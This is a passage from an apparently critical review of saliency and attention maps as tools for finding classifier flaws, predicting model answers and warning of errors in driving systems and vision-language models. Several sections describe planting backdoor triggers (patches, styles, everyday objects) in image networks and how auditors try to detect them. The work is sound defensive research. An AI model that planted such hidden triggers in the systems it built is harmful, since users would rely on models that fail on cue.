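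The two papers' results are compatible, despite their nearly opposite titles. Adebayo and colleagues measured what an unaided person can read from the maps of one model, without a sound model for comparison. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a trained classifier can extract any information about the flaw from the maps. Their classifier was trained on labelled maps from 140 models, half of which had exactly the flaw it was meant to detect. The cue was "unknown" only in that the classifier was not given the cue's location.

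The result has limited practical value because an auditor building such a detector would have to plant the suspected cue in dozens of models, and anyone who can do that can also add the cue to a few test images and see whether the answers change. The scores would be more useful if a detector trained on squares and stripes also recognised models with a different flaw, but the experiments used a separate detector for each cue. On the unaffected images, the detector may also have picked up some general effect of training on altered data rather than reliance on the cue.

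A simpler comparison is to look at many maps of the same model together. Delzer and Bender point out that a few reasonable-looking maps cannot show that a model is free of a flaw, because those images may lack the cue that triggers it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes software that divides each image into segments and records the average saliency of each segment in a table. In tests on two datasets, the tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. The method still requires a collection that includes some images with the cue.

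### Twelve triggers and an edge detector

In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Four were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label almost any photo it was pasted into "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin applied to a photo. The other four were ordinary objects. For example, the network learned to label photos that happened to contain a fork as "cicada". The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test photos and the objects on 31% to 43%, while accuracy on clean photos fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

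The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on the patches. The conditions favoured the maps because every image already contained the trigger and the researchers knew exactly where it was. They measured the correlation between each map and the true outline of the patch on 100 photos, for the ResNet50 and a VGG19 with the same patches. As a baseline they used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier.

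Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods, including input gradients and LIME, were only slightly better than it on average. Occlusion suits this task because covering a patch removes the whole cause of the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small or large features and with sets of features, as the goldfinch with two sufficient parts showed.

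An earlier version of the analysis scored the maps by their average distance from the true outline. On that measure, every method except occlusion almost always scored worse than a blank map. This makes the maps look worse than they are, because a patch covered only about 8% of the photo. A blank map is therefore correct almost everywhere, while a useful map loses points for every bright pixel outside the patch. A person would need only one clear bright spot on the smiley face to find it. Denain and Steinhardt read the 2023 results more generously, saying that most methods roughly located the trigger even though they failed to beat a simple baseline.

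### Tools that make their own pictures

Casper and colleagues also tested nine tools that synthesise or search for pictures to push the network towards a chosen answer. Unlike the attribution methods, these tools did not need any image containing the trigger. For each trigger, participants saw ten pictures from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The study had 1,000 participants, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine.

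People identified the trigger 49% of the time with the best single tool. The most successful tools were related to those used in the experiments with pasted objects. None of the nine tools reliably revealed the style triggers. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more than saliency maps while using less information. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, because they scored the maps by correlation and the synthesised pictures by how often people identified the trigger from them.

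A competition the following year produced a new record on the 12 triggers, though the styles remained hard to find (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Entrants also had to find four more triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four. One synthesised pictures, and the other ranked words by how strongly the network responded to the corresponding concepts. Both used differences between the flawed network and a sound one, as Denain and Steinhardt had done with maps. An auditor with only the suspect model could not make that comparison.

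### Maps compared with looking at examples

The pasted objects showed that a map cannot mark a cue that is missing from the image. Casper and colleagues draw a more basic objection from this, that an auditor who already has images on which the model fails can examine them without a map. She can sort them by the model's answers and look for what the failures have in common. A map is worth making only if it adds something to this inspection, and they argue that researchers have rarely shown that it does. They point to one earlier study in which maps were less helpful than example images.

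They grant one exception, from research on text. Researchers have scored each word in a passage by its influence on a language model, then used the scores to choose which word to change next when trying to cause an error. In one project this helped people find new failures of a text classifier, but it took a lot of human work and the search stayed close to the original passage.

The copyright tag on the horse photos is evidence in favor of saliency maps, because people had overlooked the tag until a map highlighted it. It doesn't fully answer the objection, though, since nobody had sorted the photos by the classifier's errors to see whether the tag would stand out. The experiments with planted flaws haven't settled the matter either, because none of them compared people who had saliency maps with people who had the same amount of time to look through the model's successes and failures.

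### Tracing a planted patch back to the training images

Bacha and George (2025) planted a red square in the bottom-right corner of training photos of sheep, and trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without a square for cows. For one of these errors, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep, and it could not mark the square because the photo did not contain one. Their method, described in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, gets around this limitation by making maps of the training images instead of the test image.

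Their method starts by asking which training images affected the answer. For a test image and a training image, it computes how the network's internal numbers $\theta$ would have to change to reduce the loss $L$ on each, and measures how well the two directions agree:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)$$

A high value means that further training on the training image would also help with the test image, and a negative value means it would hurt. The method then takes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a saliency map showing which parts of the training image matter for this test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and the map was bright on the square.

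To check that such maps mark the right pixels, Bacha and George used 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. They kept only some of the pixels in each training image, trained the network on the result for one more step, and measured the change in loss on the test image. Keeping the top 10% of pixels reduced the loss by 0.156, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. When they kept 20%, the top pixels reduced the loss by 0.078, while random pixels increased it by 0.083. The top pixels' advantage was statistically significant with up to 60% of pixels kept.

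In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training dog photos with a coloured patch in 17 steps from 0% to 100%, and tested the network on ships with the same patch. As the share rose, the network mistook more of the ships for dogs, and more of the brightest pixels in the training maps fell inside the patch. The network still recognised dogs without a patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. The maps for each step came from only five ships, and the researchers had to know about the patch to add it to those ships.

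The sheep experiment did not require that knowledge, because the test photo was an ordinary sheep. But anyone who scrolled through the training photos of sheep would also have seen the red squares. The method would be more valuable for a cue that people tend to overlook, such as a small copyright tag, or a cue with no outline, such as blur. Bacha and George tested only conspicuous patches in a fixed corner.

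## People asked to predict a classifier's answers from its maps

The best-known study of how people read saliency maps also used a deliberately flawed classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on 20 photos of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf was on snow and no husky was. On 60 other photos, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

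The researchers showed ten photos and the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got eight right and misidentified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME maps and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

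Some of this change may have come from looking at the photos a second time, because no group looked again without maps. The students also didn't have to predict any of the classifier's answers, though someone who had noticed the snow could probably have predicted the answer for another husky on snow.

*LIMEtree* (2020) later questioned the accuracy of the maps. LIME can hide a patch by filling it with its average colour, which for snow is an off-white that still looks like snow. The classifier's answer may then barely change, so the map can misjudge how much the snow matters. This doesn't weaken the evidence that the classifier relies on snow, because the 60 other photos revealed that without any map.

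### Forecasts for new photos

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat in each of seven new photos and a horse in each of seven others. Participants could consult 12 similar training photos, shown with the network's answers: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of these 12 photos, but nobody saw a map of a new photo.

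Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without, a barely statistically significant difference. The network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in ten of the 14 photos, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%.

The maps seem to have helped people predict the network's errors but not its correct detections. If the two groups were the same size, the published averages imply that both predicted about 79% of the correct detections. For misses, accuracy was about 30% without maps and 44% with them, which is still worse than guessing. The order of the photos was not fully balanced, so this breakdown is only suggestive.

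The maps also changed what people paid attention to. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw maps, 84% of the listed features were ones a map can highlight, such as a horse's legs or tail, compared with 55% among those who didn't. People with maps mentioned colour and background less often, although a network may use these too.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,150 participants. Three times, each person studied five photos with a model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new photos, again without seeing maps of them. Six groups each studied maps from a different attribution method, one group studied no maps, and a control group studied maps that marked visually striking areas without using the model.

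Each of the three tasks had about 30 people per group. The first used a wolf-and-husky classifier with the same kind of snow bias. In the second, a model distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which is hard for non-experts. The third used a ResNet50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third tasks, the model was wrong on half of the photos, so recognising the animal did not help people predict the model's answer. The table shows the average accuracy of people's predictions over the three rounds.

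| Maps studied | Wolf or husky | Plant families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control, unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Input gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on the wolves and huskies, where snow is easy to recognise once a map highlights it. On the leaves, the gains were smaller, and only the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no map. No method helped with the foxes.

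Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show which parts of an image affect a model's answer, but not which features the model uses there. For the two foxes, the marked areas looked much alike, so knowing their location did little to help people predict the answer. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the marked areas of the two classes looked more similar. This explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

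They also tested whether more faithful maps were more useful. Faithfulness is how well a map matches what happens to the output when the marked regions are changed. It did not predict which maps helped people, and some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores.

### Forecasts with a map of the same photo

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave people a map of the same photo they were asked about, whereas people in the experiments above had to apply what they had learned to a new photo. The 631 participants each saw 150 photos and guessed which of two labels a ResNet-50 had chosen. The network had mislabelled 100 of the photos.

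Bayesian Teaching selects the information most likely to lead a simulated learner to the model's answer. To make a map, the researchers covered a photo $x$ with 1,000 random masks $m_i$ and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network more confident in the label $y$:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, g(y \mid x, m_i)}{\sum_i g(y \mid x, m_i)}$$

Here $g$ is the network's probability for $y$ when it receives only the visible part. For that photo, $y$ was the model's answer, so the map depended on what participants had to guess. Colin and colleagues left maps out of their test phase because such a map can reveal the answer without helping anyone understand the model.

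One group saw maps together with helpful example photos, and another saw neither.

| | No explanation | Maps and helpful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model's correct answers predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Model's errors predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All answers predicted | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly expected the network to give the answer they would have given, a tendency the researchers call belief projection. Their predictions were therefore accurate only when the network was right. The effect was strongest for familiar classes, where people found the right answer easy and assumed the network would get it too.

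Maps weakened this assumption. Across all the groups, seeing a map raised people's odds of correctly predicting the classifier's errors by about 54%, but lowered their odds of correctly predicting its right answers by about 43%. Yang and colleagues suggest that maps reveal when the network is using strange or ambiguous features. But a network can use strange features and still be right, and then the map leads people to expect an error that doesn't happen.

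Most of the change in the table may come from people predicting errors more readily. A standard signal-detection model assumes that people's doubts follow one bell curve for errors and another, equally wide, for correct answers. Under this model, the group averages correspond to an AUC of about 0.66 without explanations and 0.68 with them, so people with explanations were hardly better at telling errors from correct answers.

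The overall gain also depends on the classifier's unusually high error rate in the experiment. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, explanations would reduce the share of answers people predicted correctly from 80% to 75%. Explanations would help overall only if the classifier was wrong more than about 36% of the time.

In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), Folke, Li and colleagues repeated the task with 160 people and included some of the unusually hard photos from ImageNet-A. Their statistical model implies that maps raised a typical participant's chance of predicting an error on these photos from about 26% to 49%. On ordinary photos, maps raised the chance of predicting an error from about 27% to 44% but lowered the chance of predicting a correct answer from 97% to 95%.

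Maps may help more with ImageNet-A photos because many of the maps are visibly odd. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) examined Grad-CAM maps for 100 of these photos. A ResNeXt network classified only 6% of them correctly, and in about 70% of the errors, the marked area missed the object entirely. For example, the network labelled a stingray "volcano", and the map showed that the background was important to that answer.

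### Comparing the map with one's own drawing

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed an account of what people do with such a map. People start from the answer they would expect without it. They then compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible label, and shift towards the label whose drawing it resembles more. If $e$ is the map and $c$ a label, the theory says

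$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}, \qquad p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda e^{-\lambda(1-s_c)}$$

In the second formula, the $e$ with an exponent is Euler's number. $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability the person gives label $c$ without a map, $s_c$ is the similarity between the map and the person's drawing for label $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly similarity affects the forecast.

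The researchers measured each part separately on 89 photos. They had 41 people predict the network's answers without maps and 46 others predict them with maps. Two more groups outlined the regions that mattered, 65 people for the true label and 72 for the wrong one.

The theory's predictions for individual photos had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the forecasts of people who saw maps. Part of this agreement arises because the theory starts from the first group's answers, but including the drawings made its predictions significantly more accurate. Seeing maps raised people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it slightly when the network was right. Maps made forecasts worse on 33 of the 89 photos.

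A hypothetical case shows how a map of the right region can mislead. Suppose a classifier tells sheep from goats only by whether the coat is curly. It receives a photo of a curly-haired goat and answers "sheep", and its map covers the whole animal. Without the map, people give a probability of 0.70 that it will answer "goat". To justify "goat" they would outline the whole animal, which has a similarity of 0.8 to the map. To justify "sheep" they would outline only the curly flank, with a similarity of 0.6. With $\lambda = 5$, their new probability for "goat" is

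$$\frac{0.70\,e^{-1}}{0.70\,e^{-1} + 0.30\,e^{-2}} \approx 0.86$$

The map has made people more confident in the wrong forecast. It correctly shows that the classifier used the animal, but it doesn't show that only the curls mattered. People read the map as if they had drawn it themselves, so they assume that the classifier also considered the horns and the shape of the head. A map covering just the flank might have helped. If the two similarities were reversed, the probability of "goat" would fall to 0.46.

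At least one medical system often relies on the right region of an image but gives the wrong answer. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a vision-language model that drafts radiology reports. On one set of chest X-rays, the region that most affected the model's answer was correct in 90.2% of cases, but the answer was correct in only 61.2%, so the region was right and the answer wrong in at least 29% of cases. The paper reasonably takes the maps as evidence that the model uses the image, but a doctor who took them as a sign of a correct answer would often be mistaken.

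### When maps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. These percentages add up to more than 100% because one study could report different results for different tasks or conditions. They don't show how large the effects were.

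Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias in the model, especially one that a location could reveal, such as reliance on the background. They also helped people learn which features a model uses to separate classes that non-experts find hard to tell apart, if those features look clearly different. They did not help people understand why a model confuses two similar classes, as with the foxes.

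When people classified images themselves with a model's help, maps rarely improved their accuracy. In some studies, maps made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Where maps did help, they did so only when the model was right. Researchers usually found the opposite when people were predicting the model's answers.

Müller also found that the quality of the maps mattered surprisingly little. In several studies, people did about as well with distorted maps as with normal ones, which suggests that the tasks did not require the information in the maps. Maps worked better when combined with examples or concepts that showed what the model had detected. But in many of these comparisons, researchers were testing their own new method, and only 53% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

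### New photos and new kinds of photo

Making a saliency map of a photo requires running the classifier on it, which also produces the classifier's answer. Asking people to guess that answer from the map can test how they interpret maps, but nobody would need the guess in practice. To forecast how a classifier handles a range of images, people would have to use maps of some images to predict its answers on others, preferably of a different kind.

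| Study | Maps people saw | Photos they made predictions about |
|---|---|---|
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Similar training photos | New photos of the same kind |
| Colin and colleagues | Photos from the study phase | New photos of the same kind |
| Yang and colleagues (2021) | The photo in question | Ordinary photos |
| Folke and colleagues | The photo in question | Ordinary photos and ImageNet-A |
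| Yang and colleagues (2022) | The photo in question | Ordinary photos and ImageNet-A |
| Shitole and colleagues | The intact photo | The same photo with parts hidden |

Only the study with hidden parts asked people to use a map of an ordinary image to predict the classifier's answers on altered images, and neither type of saliency map helped. The wolf-and-husky task is a partial exception because a husky on snow was unusual for the classifier, but participants had probably seen its answers on similar photos while studying. The experiments therefore give little direct evidence about whether people can use maps to predict a model's behaviour on images such as sketches or X-rays from another hospital.

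Many user studies from 2025 and 2026 asked people to do something other than predict a classifier's answers. In *AIM* (2025), people preferred the new model's Grad-CAM maps to those of an ordinary network in 70.7% of comparisons. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate how much they trusted a classification after seeing its map. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from a map and a partly masked image, and in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people judged which object in a photo a model was focusing on. A map can do well on all of these measures without helping people predict the classifier's answer on another image.

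*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) asked people to predict which bird species a model had chosen, and scored this separately from whether they identified the bird correctly. Separate scores matter because someone who ignores the explanation and simply recognises the bird will predict most of an accurate model's answers.

*AtomEx* (2026) came closer to a forecasting test, but used a scorecard instead of a saliency map. Thirty people studied a scorecard and six solved examples for each of three classifiers, then predicted yes-or-no answers on new photos. They did not know what the classifiers were meant to detect. Each scorecard assigned points to coloured groups of image parts, and a group counted only if it covered enough of the image. For the beagle classifier, the red group was worth five points, four other groups were worth two each, and a "yes" required six. The answer was therefore "yes"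 if the red group and at least one other counted, or if at least three of the others did. As with the goldfinch, a saliency map would not show these combinations.

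## Numbers computed from maps as warnings of error

If saliency maps are to warn of errors in a self-driving car, a program has to turn each map into a number and sound an alarm when the number crosses a threshold, because there is no time for a person to study the map. A program might also get more information from the maps than people did, because people tended to assume that a classifier would answer as they would, and a program need not be biased in this way.

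In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, combining the classifier's confidence with a score for how strongly the map concentrated on the chest barely improved error prediction over confidence alone. Driving is a more favourable case because the camera supplies many images a second, so a program can also use changes from one map to the next. A simple steering network also returns only an angle, with no confidence value that might make the map's score redundant.

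### A second network that learns from the maps

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) uses saliency maps to predict the errors of PilotNet, a small convolutional network that takes a greyscale image from a car's front camera and returns a steering wheel angle. The researchers trained PilotNet on 54,000 images, then trained a second network of the same design to predict PilotNet's error, the difference between its angle and the recorded one. The second network received only the saliency map of each image. An accurate PilotNet would have made too few errors to learn from, so they used a weakly trained version to produce the maps.

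They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe and measured how many unsafe errors the second network caught. For comparison, they trained another version of the second network on the camera images.

| Steering wheel angle | Caught using saliency maps | Caught using camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most at small steering angles, where PilotNet was most accurate. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate, and a network that predicted an error for every image would catch 100% of the errors. We therefore can't tell whether the network with maps was better at recognising errors or just predicted them more often.

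VisualBackProp, the attribution method, averages the feature maps in each layer and multiplies the averages together, working back to the image. It does not use the steering angle, so the map resembles a simplified picture of the road with the important edges highlighted. The second network may have done better because such pictures are easier to learn from, rather than because they revealed PilotNet's weaknesses. Mohseni and colleagues described their results as preliminary and left rain and fog for later work.

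### ThirdEye's alarm

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested a tool of the same name in simulated bad weather. The tool makes saliency maps by applying SmoothGrad to the steering angle, with 20 noisy copies of each camera image. It learns what maps look like in normal driving, without needing examples of failure, and raises an alarm when a map looks unusual.

The researchers tried three ways of turning a map into a number. If $h_{t,p}$ is value $p$ of the map at time $t$, and the map has $N$ values, the first two scores are

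$$a_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p h_{t,p}, \qquad d_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \left(h_{t,p} - h_{t-1,p}\right)$$

The average $a_t$ measures how bright the map is overall, while $d_t$ is meant to measure how much it has changed since the previous image. The remaining score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each map to two numbers and then rebuilds the map from them. The score is the size of the error in the rebuilt map, which should be large for unusual maps because the autoencoder is trained only on maps of normal driving.

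The reasoning behind the two simpler scores doesn't quite match the published method. Stocco and colleagues expected maps to become fainter and more scattered before a failure, but the alarm sounds when the average is unusually high. The formula for change also reduces to $a_t - a_{t-1}$, so the score would be zero if the bright area moved from the road to the sky without changing in total brightness. The paper describes all the scores as strictly positive, but these differences can be zero or negative, so the software probably calculates the change differently.

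ThirdEye sets its threshold by taking the highest score in each short window of driving in sunny weather, fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to these scores, and finding the value that only 5% of normal windows should exceed. With windows of about a second, that allows about one false alarm every 20 seconds of ordinary driving.

### Snow, fog and faulty networks

In the simulator, a network called DAVE-2, from the same NVIDIA project as PilotNet, steered a car around a track at 30 miles an hour. It had learned to drive in sunshine. A failure meant that the car left the track, and the researchers checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. They used three sets of drives:

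- 21 laps in severe conditions, such as snow at night, with large changes in lighting.
- 30 laps in rain, fog or snow, at intensities from 10% to 100%, without the changes in lighting.
- 20 laps in sunshine with faulty versions of DAVE-2, for example ones trained with wrong labels or a poor learning rate.

These drives contained 349 failures, about two-thirds of them caused by the faulty networks. ThirdEye's score for change caught 99% of the failures, and 44% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images without using the steering network, caught 86% of the failures, and 31% of its alarms were correct.

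ThirdEye outperformed SelfOracle most clearly on the faulty networks. In one drive, a car controlled by a faulty DAVE-2 went straight off the road at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds before this, while SelfOracle's rose only once the car had left the track. Until then, the camera had shown an ordinary sunny road, so a monitor that uses only the images had little to detect.

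Stocco and colleagues combined the two percentages in a score called $F_3$, which gives more weight to the share of failures caught ($R$) than to the share of alarms that are correct ($P$):

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

The paper reports an average $F_3$ of 85% for ThirdEye and 57% for SelfOracle, but SelfOracle's figure is probably too low. In severe conditions, SelfOracle caught 87% of failures, and 23% of its alarms were correct. These figures give an $F_3$ of 68%, but the paper reports 33%. The paper also reports exactly the same $F_3$ values for a second version of SelfOracle that had different results, which suggests a copying error. Correcting the error would raise SelfOracle's overall average to about 69% and reduce ThirdEye's lead from 28 points to about 16.

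### The same drives, tested again

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports a new test on the same three sets of drives. Two of the three researchers had also helped develop ThirdEye. Earlier tests had treated 15 images as one second of driving, although different computers had recorded the drives at different rates. The new test used each drive's actual rate and counted 265 failures.

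It also included monitors that estimate the uncertainty of the steering angle. One is an ensemble of several copies of DAVE-2, each trained from a different random starting point. All receive the same camera image, and the variance of their steering angles is the warning score. Monte Carlo dropout computes a similar variance by running one network repeatedly with random units switched off.

| Monitor | Failures caught, 2022 | Alarms correct, 2022 | Failures caught, 2024 | Alarms correct, 2024 |
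|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye (saliency maps) | 99% | 44% | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle (camera images) | 86% | 31% | 79% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | Not tested | Not tested | 92% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | Not tested | Not tested | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | Not tested | Not tested | 94% | 96% |

ThirdEye now had the lowest overall $F_3$, at 66%, compared with 75% for SelfOracle and 94% for the larger ensemble. About three out of four of its alarms were false. It also took 105 times as long per image as an ensemble because it had to compute a map each time. In 2022, its developers had argued that uncertainty methods generally required too much computation to run while driving, but the five-network ensemble needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image.

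Maps still had one of their advantages on the drives with faulty networks, where ThirdEye's $F_3$ was 84% and SelfOracle's was 57%. This suggests that the maps contained information about the network that the camera images lacked. But an ensemble of five reached 93% on the same drives.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Grewal and colleagues chose the best threshold and settings for each monitor using results from these same drives. The ensembles' thresholds allowed a false alarm in one normal window in 1,000, compared with one in 20 for ThirdEye. Because the ensembles consisted of newly trained, healthy networks, they could not measure the faulty network's own uncertainty on the drives that used one, and they probably reacted to the car's unusual position on the road.

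There is a more basic doubt about every monitor in the table, because it is unclear which alarms counted as false. Both papers say that false alarms were counted in the sunny drives with the healthy network, but also that the share of correct alarms was measured in abnormal conditions. If only alarms in sunny drives counted as false, a monitor could score perfectly by sounding its alarm for the whole lap whenever it detected unfamiliar conditions such as snow, without predicting when the car would leave the road. Similarly, ThirdEye's threshold came from the healthy network's maps, so scores from a faulty network's maps might always exceed it.

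### The shape of an attention map

Researchers who study vision-language models often inspect attention maps instead of saliency maps. As with saliency maps, people conclude that an answer is more trustworthy if the model focused on the relevant object.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on three small, openly available models from 2023 and 2024: LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), Qwen2-VL (7 billion) and PaliGemma (3 billion). The results may not hold for the much larger models now in use.

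For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention from the words of the answer to each patch of the image, and scaled the results so that they added up to one. If patch $s$ receives a share $m_s$, the spatial entropy of the map is

$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

Entropy is zero if all the attention is on one patch and reaches its maximum, about 6.4 for LLaVA's 576 patches, if the attention is spread evenly. The researchers also kept only the patches that made up the top 30% of attention and counted the number of separate groups they formed, $K$. Their component count, $C = K - 1$, is zero for a single group and rises as the attention splits into more groups.

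They compared entropy and the component count with whether the answer was correct on 3,090 questions. Of these, 2,000 were about counting and spatial relations, 1,000 asked whether an object was in the image, and 90 were open-ended. The correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the component count. With 95% confidence, both correlations were between −0.05 and 0.05, so even a weak relation is unlikely in this collection as a whole.

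The shape of the attention map was no more useful for predicting errors on the 1,000 questions about objects alone, where its AUC was between 0.501 and 0.505 for the three models. Checking these questions separately matters because a pooled correlation can hide opposite relations in different kinds of question. About 22% of LLaVA's correct answers came with widely scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, so focused attention might have been a good sign only on questions about objects.

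As a stronger test of attention, the researchers also trained predictors on the maps. One received 11 summary features of the maps and was right 52% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Another, for LLaVA only, received the complete maps from all 32 layers, a total of 18,432 numbers per answer. Its AUC was 0.725, so the maps contained some information about correctness. A person could not read this information from a picture, and the predictor had to learn it from answers already marked right or wrong.

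### Hidden states, confidence and repeated answers

A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token after a given layer. Mann and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from one hidden state whether the answer was correct. They also sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share that matched the most common one. The table gives AUCs for the questions about objects.

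| Warning signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the best layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Agreement among answers was a useful signal in all three models and needs no training, but it takes ten times as much computation. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. The probes did better than agreement in two of the models and worse in PaliGemma.

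The probes' lead over attention in LLaVA (0.956 against 0.725) may be less secure than it looks. The paper also lists a linear probe on LLaVA's final hidden state with an AUC of only 0.620, lower than that of the predictor trained on all the attention maps. It does not explain why this figure is so far below 0.956, although it recommends starting with the last of LLaVA's 32 layers. The test set was also small, with only 200 of the 1,000 questions left after training and tuning.

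*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, reports the same correlations for the same three models and 3,090 questions. The two papers share most of their authors and evidently describe one experiment, so the second is not a replication. For each model, the later paper reports the same AUC for the probe on the questions about objects as on the 90 open-ended questions. For PaliGemma both are 0.738, but the May paper gives 0.834 for the open-ended questions.

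The June paper's results on two other sets of questions are a reason not to dismiss confidence. On VQAv2, which contains general questions about photos, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in an image, confidence beat the probe in three of six comparisons. For Qwen2-VL on VQAv2, the AUC was 0.892 for confidence and 0.778 for the probe. Mann and colleagues had chosen the questions about objects to provoke confident mistakes, so confidence was bound to do badly on them, making it an easy baseline for an attention map to beat.

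### Needed for the answer but no guide to it

When the researchers masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. They conclude that the models need attention to extract information from the image. The paper doesn't report the effect of masking a random 30% of patches, so some of the drop may come from hiding that much of the image, whichever patches are chosen. Still, it would be surprising if the most-attended patches made no difference.

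A part of the process can be necessary without predicting success. Suppose a model attends to the right object on all 100 questions and answers 70 correctly. With the object masked, it answers only 60 correctly, so attending to the object added ten correct answers. But it attended to the object just as well on the 30 questions it got wrong, so a score for how well the map fits the object can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. Masking compares the same question with and without the evidence, but a warning system has to compare different questions, all with the evidence in view.

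Much of the processing that decides a model's answer happens after attention has collected the information. Mann and colleagues measured the correct answer's lead in score over its strongest competitor at each layer. In LLaVA, this lead emerged only around layer 21 of 32, and at the layer where right and wrong answers differed most, about 82% of the change came from the parts of the network that process each token separately. The attention map had become sharp by layer 2 and then hardly changed for about 28 layers, so it showed what the model had picked up well before it settled on an answer.

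The researchers call this symbolic detachment. It can't be the whole explanation, because they did not find it in PaliGemma, whose attention maps were equally useless as warnings of error. The simpler point about necessity applies to both models.

In about 15 of the 100 LLaVA errors that the researchers examined, the attention was compact and on the right object. For example, when asked if there was a chair, the model attended only to the chair but answered "No". In another case, PaliGemma attended sharply to a dog but wrongly answered that it was not wearing a collar. The hidden-state probe flagged this error, but PaliGemma's confidence in its answer was only 0.546, which would probably have been enough to warn a cautious user.

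Counting produced more confident errors. When shown an image of three baseball players, LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92, although its attention formed three separate groups. The number of groups matched the correct answer but did not predict the model's error. Sampling several answers was more useful, because the model often switched between "Three" and "Four" on questions like this.

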